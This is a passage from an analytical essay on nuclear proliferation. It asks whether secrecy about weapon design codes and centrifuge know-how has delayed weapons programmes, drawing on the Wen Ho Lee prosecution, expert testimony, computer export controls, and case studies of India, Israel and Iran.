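Uranium has also become easier to enrich. The history of the gas centrifuge shows how knowledge about making fissile material can spread in the same way as knowledge about weapons. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union after the Second World War. In 1958 he moved to the University of Virginia, where he reproduced the Soviet machine for the US government and described it in an unclassified report in 1960. American officials then classified further work in the field, but copies of the report were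 already in circulation. By 1965 the university had no spare copies to send to people who asked.

The report influenced the centrifuge programmes of Pakistan, Iraq and Libya. It encouraged Britain to return to centrifuges, and the British programme later became part of Urenco. Khan took Urenco's technology to Pakistan, and his network sold centrifuges to Libya. Mahdi Obeidi, who led Iraq's centrifuge programme, says he got his copy of the report from an Italian on its original distribution list.

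Other countries developed centrifuges with less help. At least nine that are not known to have been seeking a bomb at the time developed the technology, which gave them the ability to make weapons material. Australia's project started with two engineers and had no more than six researchers during its first three years. Small groups with public information and ordinary workshops could evidently get a simple centrifuge to work, but enriching enough uranium for weapons takes a plant with many machines and far more people.

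Iraq had to go abroad for what the open literature left out. According to Albright, the leaders of its centrifuge programme realised early on that Iraq could not make the parts of a modern Western machine accurately enough. They got designs from foreign experts and sought parts for 50 centrifuges from companies in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. In 1989, 22 members of the programme took a course at a German firm under false pretences, and one of them slipped into a restricted hall to copy the arrangement of its pipes and valves. Iraq was in a hurry and was trying to build a more advanced machine than Australia's first one, so it depended more on outsiders and export controls could slow it down more easily.

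Even if material is the main obstacle, secrecy can still matter, because some of the most consequential secrets in these programmes concerned how to make the material. Guarding existing stocks of uranium and plutonium cannot stop a government that learns to produce its own. Pakistan obtained these production secrets from a commercial company, not a weapons laboratory.

The spread of centrifuges also makes keeping design codes secret more useful. If a future programme can enrich uranium in a few years, designers working without foreign codes will have less time to finish before their work delays the bomb.

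## The Wen Ho Lee case: what a copied set of design codes is worth

In 1993 and 1994 Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, copied the laboratory's classified design codes, with their data and input files, to an unclassified computer system and then to portable tapes. The two codes that Pakistan bought from the US government, by contrast, were unclassified and could not model a nuclear explosion by themselves. Nobody has shown that another country obtained any of what Lee copied, so we cannot learn from the case whether stolen codes speed up a weapons programme. But prosecutors had to explain why the copying was dangerous, and weapons designers testified about what the files would be worth to a foreign government. One thought the files could change the world's balance of power, while another thought the harm would be marginal.

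### What Lee copied

Lee, a mechanical engineer by training, worked in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs thermonuclear weapons. Janet Reno, then the Attorney General, and Louis Freeh, then the director of the FBI, gave the most detailed public account of the copying in *Statement for the Record* (2000). They told Congress that Lee moved the equivalent of 400,000 pages of weapons files, and that the work took him nearly 40 hours over 70 days.

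Los Alamos divided its computer system into a secure part for classified work and an open part. Lee had to mark each classified file as unclassified before he could move it to the open part. His own computer had no tape drive then, so he made the tapes on a colleague's machine in another division. In 1997 he made one more tape, directly from the secure system, with newer data on nuclear testing.

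The government listed three kinds of file. The source codes simulated weapon designs and compared their predictions with real test results. The data files held measurements from nuclear tests, yield calculations and the properties of weapon materials. The input files gave the exact dimensions of American weapons, from early atomic bombs to the most modern warheads. Some of the codes came in two versions, one for Cray supercomputers and one for other machines, so a country under a computer embargo, as France had been, might still have been able to run them.

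According to Reno and Freeh, only two sites in the world held such a complete collection before Lee made his tapes. Ten of the tapes contained classified files. Investigators found three in his office, and Lee said he had destroyed the other seven. Shortly before he pleaded guilty, he revealed that he had also made copies, so 14 or more tapes could have been missing.

A spy might not have needed the tapes, because some of the files stayed on the open system for as long as six years. Cheryl Wampler, a computer expert at Los Alamos, testified that they were open to "not-very-sophisticated hackers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prosecutors Raise Stakes in Nuclear Secrets Case*.

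### From 59 counts to one

The FBI's original case on Lee, opened in 1996, concerned a different loss. Officials suspected that China had obtained secrets about the W-88, a modern American warhead for submarine missiles. By the end of 1998 the FBI had not been able to verify that Lee was responsible. Robert Vrooman, a former counterintelligence officer at Los Alamos, later testified that the only motive anyone had suggested for Lee was his Chinese ethnicity. Reno and Freeh denied that ethnicity had played any part.

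In March 1999 investigators searched Lee's office and found a list of the files he had copied. The laboratory dismissed him that month, and in December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts. Thirty-nine of the counts fell under the Atomic Energy Act and carried a possible life sentence. Judge James Parker denied him bail after a three-day hearing, and Lee spent the next nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement.

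On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of keeping a single tape of national defence information without authorisation. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records that Parker dismissed the other 58 counts and sentenced Lee to the 278 days he had already served. Parker told Lee that he had committed a serious crime and deserved punishment. He also apologised for the conditions of Lee's detention and said he had been "led astray" by the executive branch when he refused Lee bail.

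Reno and Freeh said that they could have proved every count. They accepted the plea mainly because Lee agreed to answer questions about the missing tapes, and also because one of Parker's rulings would have exposed weapons secrets at a public trial. They acknowledged the FBI had found "no direct evidence" that Lee gave classified information to a foreign government. As part of the agreement, Lee swore that he had never done so or intended to.

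Because there was no trial, no jury heard the two sides' experts, and no court ever decided how much the files were worth.

### Two weapons designers disagree

The prosecution's most widely quoted witness was Stephen Younger, a weapons scientist at Los Alamos. At the bail hearing in December 1999, he said the files, in the hands of someone who knew how to use them, could "change the global strategic balance". The following August, the defence called John Richter, a retired Los Alamos weapons designer who had also studied other countries' weapons for American intelligence. Both men appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 3 October 2000. Their exchange is probably the best public debate between designers about the value of codes, and was published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Continuation of Oversight of the Wen Ho Lee Case* (2001).

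Younger's main argument was about approximations. Even the largest computers cannot handle everything that happens in a nuclear explosion, so programmers have to decide what to leave out. He considered knowing which approximations are "good enough" to be among the most sensitive knowledge in weapons design. Without it, experienced physicists could waste a lot of time finding approximations that were both accurate and fast. The American codes contained answers that hundreds of people had worked out over decades, with data from more than 1,000 tests.

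Secrecy about codes could therefore delay a programme even if all the underlying physics were public. In the delay formula, the time those physicists wasted would be part of s, the extra design time that secrecy causes. Younger did not estimate how long this would be.

Richter thought the codes were the least sensitive part of the collection, because they described physics that in some cases dated to the 17th century. He had told Parker that 99 per cent of the material was unclassified, and the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported the figure as applying to the information Lee had copied. Richter told the senators he had meant only the source codes. He agreed that the data and input files were classified for good reason.

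The 99 per cent figure is a poor measure of value even for the codes. If Younger was right, a designer would want to know which pieces of public physics the Americans had combined and what they had left out. Those choices might make up very little of a program and still save a newcomer a lot of work.

Richter's stronger argument was that the tapes left out most of what a builder needs. He compared an input file to part of a recipe, which is of little use without a kitchen, the ingredients and a skilled cook. The input file he had seen gave dimensions of part of the W-88 but did not explain how to make the materials, finish the surfaces or check the quality of the parts. He guessed that the full instructions for one weapon would fill about a foot of shelf space.

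He also doubted that an established nuclear power would change its weapons because of what it read. When he and his colleagues studied other countries' designs, they found them interesting but "did not rush to the laboratory" to copy them. He expected Chinese designers to react the same way, and called the possible effect "marginally harmful, at worst".

Younger and Richter agreed on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Younger accepted that a country would still need fissile material, engineering skills and capable scientists to produce a weapon. Richter agreed that some of the data on the tapes could come only from nuclear tests. They disagreed mainly about what a foreign government would want the files for.

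Richter was thinking of a country that wanted advanced weapons like those of the United States. Such weapons require four special nuclear materials, and he said that newer nuclear states such as India and Pakistan did not have all of them. Younger replied that a country could build a basic weapon with only one or two. He thought the files could let a new nuclear state design "relatively crude but nevertheless effective" weapons without testing them. Richter conceded that the information could matter a great deal to a country that built up the necessary industry and was willing to spend the money.

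Younger's claim about crude weapons is plausible, but he may overstate what the codes would add. The United States dropped its first uranium bomb without testing the design, and the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment believed their fission design was credible without a test. A new nuclear state might therefore build a crude bomb without American codes, though the codes would give it more confidence in the bomb and might let it finish the design sooner.

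Neither Younger nor Richter based his testimony on an examination of the missing tapes. Younger relied on lists of the files and information about their contents. Reno and Freeh complained that the defence's experts had conceded they had not reviewed the tapes, although Richter told the Senate that he had seen one of the input files. Younger testified for the prosecution, which needed to show that releasing Lee would be dangerous. Richter testified for the defence and said he thought the penalties under the Atomic Energy Act were too harsh.

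Senator Arlen Specter also challenged the prosecution's claims, noting that the files were classified as Secret Restricted Data, a level below Top Secret, and that government rules allowed people to mail such documents. Younger answered that officials considered this level sufficient and that readers also needed a special clearance. The low classification is weak evidence of what a foreign designer could do with the files, because it reflects how officials applied their rules. It is still hard to reconcile with another prosecution witness's description of the files as the "crown jewels" of the American arsenal.

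### The Cox Report and Garwin's reply

In May 1999, before Lee's indictment, a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox published a declassified report alleging that China had stolen American nuclear secrets. Its most serious claims concerned design information on the W-88 and on the W-70, a neutron warhead designed to release more of its energy as radiation.

The evidence on the W-88 was a classified Chinese document that an informant brought to the CIA in 1995. It contained some secret information about the warhead. American intelligence agencies reviewed the case in a separate damage assessment but did not know whether China had obtained any blueprints.

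In his reply to the Cox Report, Garwin argued that China would not build the W-88 even if it had every detail. The United States had made the warhead narrow so that it would land very accurately, which matters for attacking missile silos. China's strategy only required it to be able to retaliate against cities, and for that the narrow shape would be an expensive handicap. A copy would also need advances in electronics and other supporting equipment, which might be harder to achieve than the nuclear components. China also did not need American help to build adequate warheads, since it had developed its own hydrogen bomb in less than three years.

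Garwin wrote after news of Lee's copying had come out, and he was equally doubtful about the codes. He thought it unclear whether they would do much for China's future designs. He quoted Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, who wrote that no nation would stockpile a weapon "based on another nation's computer codes". Garwin added that Chinese designers could already learn from open research in astrophysics and fusion, which had taken computing methods well beyond those of the 1970s.

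Much of this argument is about copying a particular warhead. A designer can also use a foreign code to improve his own weapon, and China might do this even if it had no interest in the W-88. Garwin was writing before the public knew whether design information had accompanied the codes. The government later reported that Lee had copied input files for a range of American weapons, which made the collection more valuable than the codes alone.

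The best evidence against Garwin's view is the damage assessment. Notra Trulock, a former intelligence chief at the Department of Energy, told the Senate that the assessment had concluded that stolen information "probably accelerated" China's development of modern nuclear weapons. If so, secrecy had been slowing China down until the theft. But Trulock did not say how many years China gained, and he was defending his own role in a disputed investigation. The finding also concerned design information, so it does not show that codes would have had the same effect.

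According to Trulock, Richter was in a group of laboratory scientists that reached much the same conclusion in 1995. That is hard to reconcile with Richter's later testimony that Lee's files would help China little. Both could be right if China gained most from American information while it was developing modern warheads and had less to learn afterwards.

### Why a code depends on tests

Garwin and Agnew both assumed that nobody should trust a weapon based on calculations alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers who had the best codes and the fastest computers in the world, and the designers explained why even these were not enough.

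A modern American design code had between 100,000 and a million lines. Most of the physics behind it was well established, but designers could not solve all the equations for a real weapon, or even write them all down. One designer said the codes still left out "major pieces of physics". Another estimated that they accounted for 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 per cent.

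Designers made up for these gaps by calibrating the codes against test results, and they did not use a new code until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests. Their predictions were almost never exactly right, and they considered one "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it.

Even a correct prediction did not prove that the code was sound. Most measurements gave only the combined result of everything that happened in the explosion, and several models could account for the same result. A model might fit one test and be badly wrong for the next design. Designers most wanted to put instruments inside the device, but it would then fail to work.

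The United States therefore used between 10 and 30 per cent of its nuclear tests to study the physics and check the models, rather than to try out a particular weapon. Dennis, drawing on the same research, describes these physics and model tests as tests of the codes' reliability. Garwin counts 1,030 American tests, so this share is roughly 100 to 300 tests. China has carried out 45 tests in total.

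A thief would get some of the benefit of this testing along with the code, but could trust the code less for a design unlike those the Americans had tested. Lee's data files included some test results, which would have helped, but they came from American weapons. A country that had never tested a weapon would have no results from its own designs to check the code against.

This objection matters less for a simple bomb. An error of 25 per cent could be serious for an engineer who wants the lightest possible warhead, but would hardly matter to a government that wants to threaten a city. That government's main risk is a larger error that makes the bomb fail altogether. Garwin thought that even a simple implosion weapon, of the type used at Nagasaki, would need testing before it deserved any confidence. Younger asked only whether other countries would take the weapon seriously, which might be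 enough for a government that mainly wants to deter its neighbours.

### The people who know when the code is wrong

The users of a code must also be able to tell when its answer is wrong. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees called this ability judgement, a feel for which parts of a code to trust and how a weapon will respond to heat, ageing or small faults in production. One interviewee tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

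New designers learned by working with experienced ones, who reviewed their calculations and their reading of test results. According to the interviewees, a physicist with a suitable background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of only 80 around 1976. Another thought there were about 70 in the late 1980s, divided between Livermore and Los Alamos. Dennis writes that there were only 50 even at the height of the Cold War, but his source gives the peak as 80.

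If a foreign government needed ten years to train people to use a stolen code properly, the code would save it much less time than the code had taken to write. But the designers themselves estimated the ten years, and they had reasons to stress how rare their skills were. The estimate was also for an unusually difficult job, because American designers were making weapons so light and compact that a small change in conditions could cause them to fail. The physics of larger, simpler weapons is "quite forgiving", as one source told MacKenzie and Spinardi, so designing them takes less judgement.

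A stolen code would therefore be most valuable for designing advanced warheads, which require heavy calculation, but it would also be hardest to use for them, because they require experienced people and a record of tests as well. A simple fission bomb requires less of all three.

### Who would gain the most

A country that already has test data and designers can therefore benefit most from stolen codes. China could have run an American code on its own past tests and seen where the predictions failed. Its designers would have recognised many of the approximations and understood why the Americans had chosen the others. Younger thought that a nuclear power could use the codes to maintain or improve its weapons, and that the files might reveal weaknesses in American warheads.

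The delay formula supports this view, because a country that already has its fissile material can finish a warhead sooner if it saves any time on design.

Such a country also needs foreign codes the least, because it has its own. China would gain only what the American codes could do that its own could not. Richter thought that gain would be small, while Younger considered the American codes the best in the world and said no other country could have made some of the measurements behind them. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing both sets of codes.

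The table compares the two kinds of recipient, using the testimony of Younger and Richter and what MacKenzie and Spinardi learned about calibration.

| Files | New nuclear state | Established nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Source codes | Could avoid a long search for workable approximations, but has no tests of its own to check them against | Can check them against its own tests, but already has codes |
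| Data files | Could get measurements that are otherwise available only from nuclear tests | Already has some of its own data, but could gain better measurements |
| Input files | Could see the dimensions of tested weapons, but may be unable to make the parts | Could learn how American weapons work and where they are vulnerable, but may prefer its own designs |

China stopped testing in July 1996. Because it could no longer use nuclear tests to check ageing warheads, American codes and test data would have become more useful for maintaining its existing weapons. They would have become less useful for developing new ones if Garwin was right that China would have to test any weapon based on American information before deploying it. He concluded that the United States should ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, because a ban on tests would limit what any country could do with stolen designs.

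Garwin worried less about China, though, than about a new nuclear state obtaining American, Russian or Chinese weapon designs from the 1950s or 1960s. An established nuclear power may be better able to use a secret, but the secret might help a new state get its first bomb sooner.

Lee's collection could also have helped such a state, because the input files covered designs as far back as early atomic weapons. Those older designs would be easier to build than the W-88, although the files would still have lacked the manufacturing instructions that Richter described. If a new nuclear state had used the files to build a bomb, the stolen dimensions in them would have helped it more than the codes.

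## India, Israel and Iran: designing weapons with few tests or none

The case for keeping codes secret is strongest when a country cannot test. France and China could explode a device and measure the result, but a government that cannot test has to rely on its calculations, and a good foreign code might give it confidence it could not get otherwise. India tested once in 1974 and not again until 1998. Israel has never acknowledged a test, and Iran had not tested a weapon when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

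### Why a test ban makes codes more valuable

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* (Prager and Córdova Carrizales, 2026) reports that 187 countries have signed it and that only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. It maintains its weapons through stockpile stewardship, a programme that combines laboratory experiments with simulation.

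Paine and McKinzie (1998) argued in *Does the U.S. Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship Program Pose a Proliferation Threat?* that the programme could weaken the test ban treaty. Both worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and *Science & Global Security* published a shorter version of their paper. They thought the treaty's main benefit was to keep more countries from developing efficient fission weapons and hydrogen bombs. But the Department of Energy wanted codes that could calculate an explosion from basic physics. The head of weapons computing at Los Alamos said future codes must do without "fudge" factors, the corrections that designers take from past tests.

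A code that worked from physics alone would be much more useful to a thief than the ones Wen Ho Lee copied, because a country without test data could have more confidence in it. If research towards such codes spread, other countries could recover some of the ability that the test ban had denied them.

Paine and McKinzie worried more about ordinary scientific exchange than about theft. The Department planned to spend $4 billion on weapons computing between 1997 and 2003, and it offered five universities $20 million to $30 million each over five years to work on large simulations. Four of the five chose subjects such as gas turbines and exploding stars, but Paine and McKinzie thought the physics partly overlapped with that of weapons. At a meeting of plasma physicists in Pittsburgh in 1997, nuclear weapons laboratory staff gave 60 per cent of the invited talks on laser fusion and similar methods.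 Scientists from Israel's nuclear research centre in the Negev also spoke there.

The laboratories had their own reasons for publishing. Stephen Younger, who later testified against Lee, wrote that foreign scientists who saw good work by American scientists at conferences would respect American weapons. He called this "scientific deterrence". He also thought that review by outside scientists could partly replace nuclear tests as a check on the laboratories' judgement.

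Paine and McKinzie were making a forecast, and they admitted that it is usually impossible to show that withholding any one piece of knowledge prevents a particular country from getting the bomb. Their forecast also depended on codes being able to largely replace tests. Miller, a former director of Livermore, writes in a later assessment, *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, that stewardship still uses the approach the United States validated over fifty years of testing. A newcomer that copied the codes would not gain that experience.

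The American government did not expect codes to replace tests completely, either. In July 1996 a White House official, Robert Bell, said the test ban treaty would "rule out opportunities to create new weapon types", according to the Arms Control Association. If the United States, with the best codes and more than 1,000 tests, could not design new types of weapon by calculation alone, a country with a copy of those codes probably could not either, though it might use them to gain confidence in a simpler bomb.

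Experts discussed the same problem at Harvard in November 1999, while Congress was still reacting to the allegations of Chinese spying. In her introduction to the proceedings, *Secrecy Versus Openness* (Belfer Center), Jennifer Weeks reported the view that a test ban gives countries such as China a new reason to spy, because they can no longer learn from their own tests.

Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons designer, told the workshop that the secrets of weapons design were by then largely "out of the bag". Ordinary desktop computers were far faster than the machines the United States had used to design its small hydrogen bombs. German researchers working on civilian fusion had also published codes for calculating how matter behaves at extreme temperatures and pressures. McKinzie agreed that the key information for simple fission weapons was widely available. He concluded that governments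 should focus on protecting information about fusion, which could help a country make its bombs more powerful.

Nobody at the workshop could name information released under the Department of Energy's openness programme of the 1990s that had directly helped a country acquire nuclear weapons. This is only limited evidence that the releases did no harm, because officials may not have known what to look for. One participant said intelligence agencies had consistently failed to tell the Department what information countries of concern needed most.

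The workshop also heard how secrecy can defeat its own purpose. In the early 1970s the physicist John Holdren wrote an article warning that civilian fusion research could spread weapons knowledge. Security reviewers delayed the article for years, and by the time it appeared, some of the information that worried him was already public.

### What governments expected from computer controls

A weapons design code is of little use without a computer that can run it, and governments can block exports of computers more easily than the spread of ideas. American officials had already restricted computer exports to France in the 1960s. GAO's *Controlling Exports of Dual-Use, Nuclear-Related Equipment* (1983) explains that later controls were adopted because computers were essential to designing nuclear weapons and let designers assess a weapon "without resorting to an actual test".

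The controls fell far short of an embargo. In the year to June 1982, the Commerce Department issued about 5,840 export licences for computers and related equipment, worth $1.3 billion. A committee of several agencies reviewed the most sensitive applications, for computers and other goods. It denied 27 of the 79 it reviewed for countries that might be seeking a bomb. Officials often preferred letting an American company sell a machine with conditions to seeing a foreign competitor sell one without any.

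In January 1996 the Clinton administration loosened the rules on computer exports. It measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and sorted countries into four tiers. Civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, could now get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Military buyers and suspected weapons programmes still needed a licence for machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for such computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997.

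The administration relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which argued that governments would soon be unable to control machines below 7,000 MTOPS at a reasonable cost. GAO found that the study had no empirical evidence for this claim. The study also had not examined what countries of concern could do with the computers, although this was part of its assignment. Its main author explained that the government did not collect such information systematically.

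Government departments disagreed about what the controls achieved. Commerce told GAO that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, but produced no research of its own when GAO asked for it. The Defense Department considered high-performance computers important for developing weapons of mass destruction.

The Department of Energy's study of the nuclear side, which covered Pakistan among other countries, came in June 1998, two and a half years after the rules changed. The department concluded that how much a faster computer helped depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether the designers had good data from relevant tests. The table lists the department's findings, as GAO summarises them, beside the number of tests that Prager and Córdova Carrizales give for each country.

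| Country | Nuclear tests | Expected benefit from faster computers |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 715 | Smaller, because of its long test experience, but more confidence in existing weapons |
| China | 45 | The greatest of any country, particularly under a test ban |
| India and Pakistan | Fewer than 10 each | Greater after May 1998, because their tests had produced data |
| A new nuclear state | None | Little, because personal computers were adequate for simple designs |

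These findings complicate the argument that codes matter most to a country that cannot test. Codes and computers can substitute for tests, but they also depend on test data. China stood to gain most because it had a fair amount of that data and had just given up the chance to collect more. Controls on large computers would hardly affect a country that had never tested.

The controls were hard to enforce even where they might have helped. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. American inspectors could check a machine's location but not what it was calculating. By the end of the decade, according to GAO's *Computer Export Controls*, only 3.4 per cent of the high-performance computers going to certain sensitive countries required a licence.

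Nobody seems to have measured the result. Christopher Cox's House Select Committee was eager to show that China had benefited from American technology, but it acknowledged that there was limited information on how China used these machines for military purposes.

### India: a quick first test and a disputed hydrogen bomb

Of the designers on Hymans's list, only India's did not have to wait for material. M in the delay formula was therefore close to zero, so any extra design time caused by secrecy would have delayed the first test by the same amount.

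The delay still cannot have been very long. By the usual account, Indian physicists began serious theoretical work in the late 1960s, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the construction of a device in 1972, and India exploded it in May 1974. Codes could have saved at most part of the two years after her approval, because the team also had to make and assemble the components in that time. They might have shortened the earlier theoretical work more, but finishing the design sooner would have led to an earlier test only if the government had been ready to approve it.

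Secrecy is even less likely to explain the 24 years before the next tests. India's leaders hesitated for years over whether to build an arsenal. India evidently had a device ready to explode by 1995, when they prepared for a test and then called it off after the United States detected the preparations and objected.

The computer controls delayed Indian purchases. In the 1980s the American government refused to sell India the powerful Cray supercomputer it wanted, but in 1987 it agreed to supply a smaller model for weather forecasting, under supervision. India set up a state computing centre the following year, and in 1991 the centre introduced its first Param supercomputer.

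By the late 1990s these controls had probably stopped mattering much to India's weapons designers. American officials believed the latest Param machines ran at about 2,000 MTOPS, although India did not let them test one. The Department of Energy thought that after its 1998 tests India could make better use of computers running at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The Param computers contained American microprocessors, so India had obtained the parts even though the United States withheld complete machines. According to GAO, American companies also exported 19 high-performance computers to India between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licences. Nothing in GAO's account suggests that weapons designers used them.

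India refused to sign the test ban in 1996. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said India could not accept limits on its capability while other countries would not commit to eliminating their weapons. When India tested in May 1998, its government said one purpose was to collect data for better computer simulation of weapons designs. It then announced a voluntary halt to testing. India therefore seems to have concluded, as the Department of Energy did, that a country needs at least a few tests before it can rely on calculation.

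The most important of these tests may not have worked as planned. Indian scientists announced that one device was thermonuclear and had yielded about 45 kilotons, out of nearly 60 for the three devices exploded together on 11 May. Most foreign seismologists who studied the shock waves estimated a total of between 10 and 20 kilotons. Paine and McKinzie also noted that the accuracy of India's claims was in question. Seismic estimates depend on the local rock, which Indian scientists knew better than outsiders did, so the seismic evidence alone could not show who was right.

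In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had coordinated the defence research organisation's part in the tests, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its intended yield, which made the doubts harder to dismiss as foreign scepticism. Rajagopala Chidambaram, who led the atomic energy programme in 1998, disagreed, saying that analysis of radioactive samples from the site supported the announced figure. Both men had an interest in the outcome, since Santhanam wanted India to keep the option of testing again and Chidambaram's organisation had designed the device. The government has not published the data outsiders would need to judge who is right.

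If Santhanam was right, India may be the best example of a country that ended up with a less advanced weapon because of code secrecy. With a foreign code calibrated against many hydrogen bomb tests, the designers might have found the fault before 1998, or afterwards, when India's moratorium prevented them from testing a corrected version. On this account, secrecy would have done little to delay India's first bomb, but it might have delayed a reliable hydrogen bomb by decades.

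But a poor result would not prove that India needed better codes. A faulty component or a mistake in assembly could have caused it, and a code would not have revealed either. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test failed even though its designers had American codes and computers. Information about how to build a weapon compact enough for a missile to carry may have been as useful to India as a better simulation. According to the Belfer Center, Department of Energy official Kenneth Baker warned in 1998 that papers released by mistake contained design information especially valuable to countries, such as India and Pakistan, that wanted to turn their devices into usable weapons.

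### Israel: progress without an acknowledged test

Israel is the clearest example of a country that built a nuclear arsenal without openly testing it. France agreed in 1957 to help build the reactor at Dimona and the underground plant that separates plutonium from the reactor's fuel. Historians generally believe that Israel had its first separated plutonium by about 1966 and assembled its first crude devices just before the war of June 1967.

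If those dates are right, the first device was finished at most about a year after the plutonium became available, so secrecy about codes cannot have delayed it by longer than that. Secrecy may not have delayed it at all, since the designers still had to turn the plutonium into components, and the date seems to have been set by a threat of war rather than by the completion of a calculation.

Israel may also have learned from other countries' explosions. Paine and McKinzie repeat reports that Israeli weapon scientists took part in the early French tests in Algeria. They describe a 1979 event over the South Atlantic as a "probable but not proven" nuclear test and mention very low-yield experiments in caves in the Negev. None of this has been officially confirmed. If the reports about Algeria are correct, Israel's designers had seen how real devices behaved before they built their own and would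 have needed foreign codes less.

The best official evidence on Israel's codes is a 1987 assessment by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon. American specialists had visited Israeli laboratories to compare their technology with that of NATO countries. They judged that Israel was developing the kind of codes it would need to make hydrogen bombs, and that its fission weapons technology roughly matched that of the American programme between 1955 and 1960. The Pentagon released part of the assessment in 2015, after the researcher Grant Smith sued for it.

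Israel reached a level of weapons design similar to the American level of 1955 to 1960 about 30 years after the United States did, but it also started more than 20 years later. The United States needed 10 to 15 years after its first bomb to reach that level, and it carried out nearly 200 tests by the end of 1958. Israel needed about 20 years after its first devices, perhaps five to ten years longer than the United States, and carried out few tests or none.

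Secrecy about codes could account for some of those years, but so could the lack of tests, a much smaller scientific workforce and a government that may not have wanted advanced weapons very urgently. Israel also had advantages over the early Americans, including better computers and a large open literature. Secrecy may have forced Israel to repeat work that others had already done, but by 1987 Israel was writing its own codes despite the restrictions.

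The assessment does not establish that Israel ever built a hydrogen bomb. Developing a code is an early step, and Israel might have stopped at a more powerful kind of fission weapon. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside the plant, and some weapons experts who examined them concluded that Israel had gone beyond simple designs. Without a confirmed test or official records, outsiders cannot say how well Israel's weapons would work or how much American codes would improve them.

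### Iran: modelling without a decision to build

Iran is the only one of the three countries where international inspectors have reported in detail on computer modelling. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published its evidence on possible weapons work, much of which came from member states' intelligence services. Two member states had told the agency that Iranian scientists modelled parts of a nuclear explosive in 2008 and 2009. The agency said it saw no clear use for such studies other than for a nuclear weapon. Iran denied ever having a weapons programme and called much of the evidence forged.

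In its final assessment, published in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had done computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. It described the calculations as incomplete and fragmented, and noted that some of the modelling could apply to conventional explosives. Iran had run a coordinated effort until the end of 2003, but according to the agency, the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills. The agency had no credible sign of weapons work after 2009.

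Iran's calculations may have been "incomplete and fragmented" because the group lacked a good code, or because it lost its funding and orders when the coordinated effort stopped. The inspectors' findings fit the second explanation better, because the whole programme wound down in 2003, not just the calculations. Iran also had outside help that did not involve codes. The IAEA reported that a foreign expert with experience in his own country's weapons programme had helped with explosives research, and Iran admitted that Khan's network had given it a document on working with uranium metal.

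Fissile material was the larger obstacle in those years. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent only in 2021. Weapons designers usually want about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium by mid-June 2025, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further.

By 2024, only weeks of enrichment remained, so secrecy about design codes could have delayed Iran, even though such secrecy had made no difference in 2009.

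In June 2024 the news site Axios reported that American and Israeli intelligence agencies were examining information about computer modelling by Iranian scientists that could be relevant to nuclear weapons, though officials were unsure what the modelling was for. In February 2025 the *New York Times* reported that American officials believed a group of Iranian scientists was looking for a quicker way to build a cruder bomb. Both reports relied on unnamed officials, and neither showed that Iran had obtained foreign codes.

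American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the programme he suspended in 2003. Israel was more alarmed and cited secret Iranian work on a weapon as one reason for attacking that June. If the American judgement was correct, Iran had not turned its uranium into a weapon because its leaders had not decided to, rather than because they lacked a design.

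Besides doing calculations, Iran still had to finish enriching the uranium, turn it into metal components, and combine them with explosives and electronics in a working device. A missile warhead would also have to be small enough for the missile to carry and strong enough to survive the flight. Estimates of the time needed ranged from a few months for a crude device to a year or more for a missile warhead. For a simple design, restrictions on large computers would probably have added little to that time.

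There is no good evidence that restricted codes delayed an Iranian bomb in the period up to June 2025. They may have made Iran's modelling slower and less reliable, but Iran lacked the fissile material for a weapon until about 2021 and apparently did not decide to build one after that, which is enough to explain why it had none. Iran had not produced a finished design that outsiders could examine, so it is too early to say whether secrecy limited the sophistication of its designs.

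The attacks of June 2025 affected both parts of the delay formula, the time Iran needed to get material (M) and the time it needed to design a weapon. American and Israeli bombing badly damaged the enrichment plants, and the IAEA could no longer verify where the 60 per cent uranium was. If Iran could not recover that stock, it would again need years to get material, and its designers would again have time to spare. If it could, the wait for material might still be short. Israel also killed more than ten nuclear scientists, some of whom it accused of weapons work. Their colleagues could keep copies of any programs they had written, but would have to replace the judgement needed to use them. A foreign code might then be more useful to Iran because it could contain some of the lost experience, but Iran would also have fewer people able to tell when the code's results were wrong.

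## All nuclear programmes compared: what statistics can show about delay

A case history can show which task finished last in one country. Political scientists have studied whether secrecy slowed weapons programmes in general by comparing all the known programmes, using lists of when each began and how it ended. Programmes became slower as the design secrets leaked out, although they should have become faster if secret design knowledge had been the main obstacle.

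### Later programmes did worse

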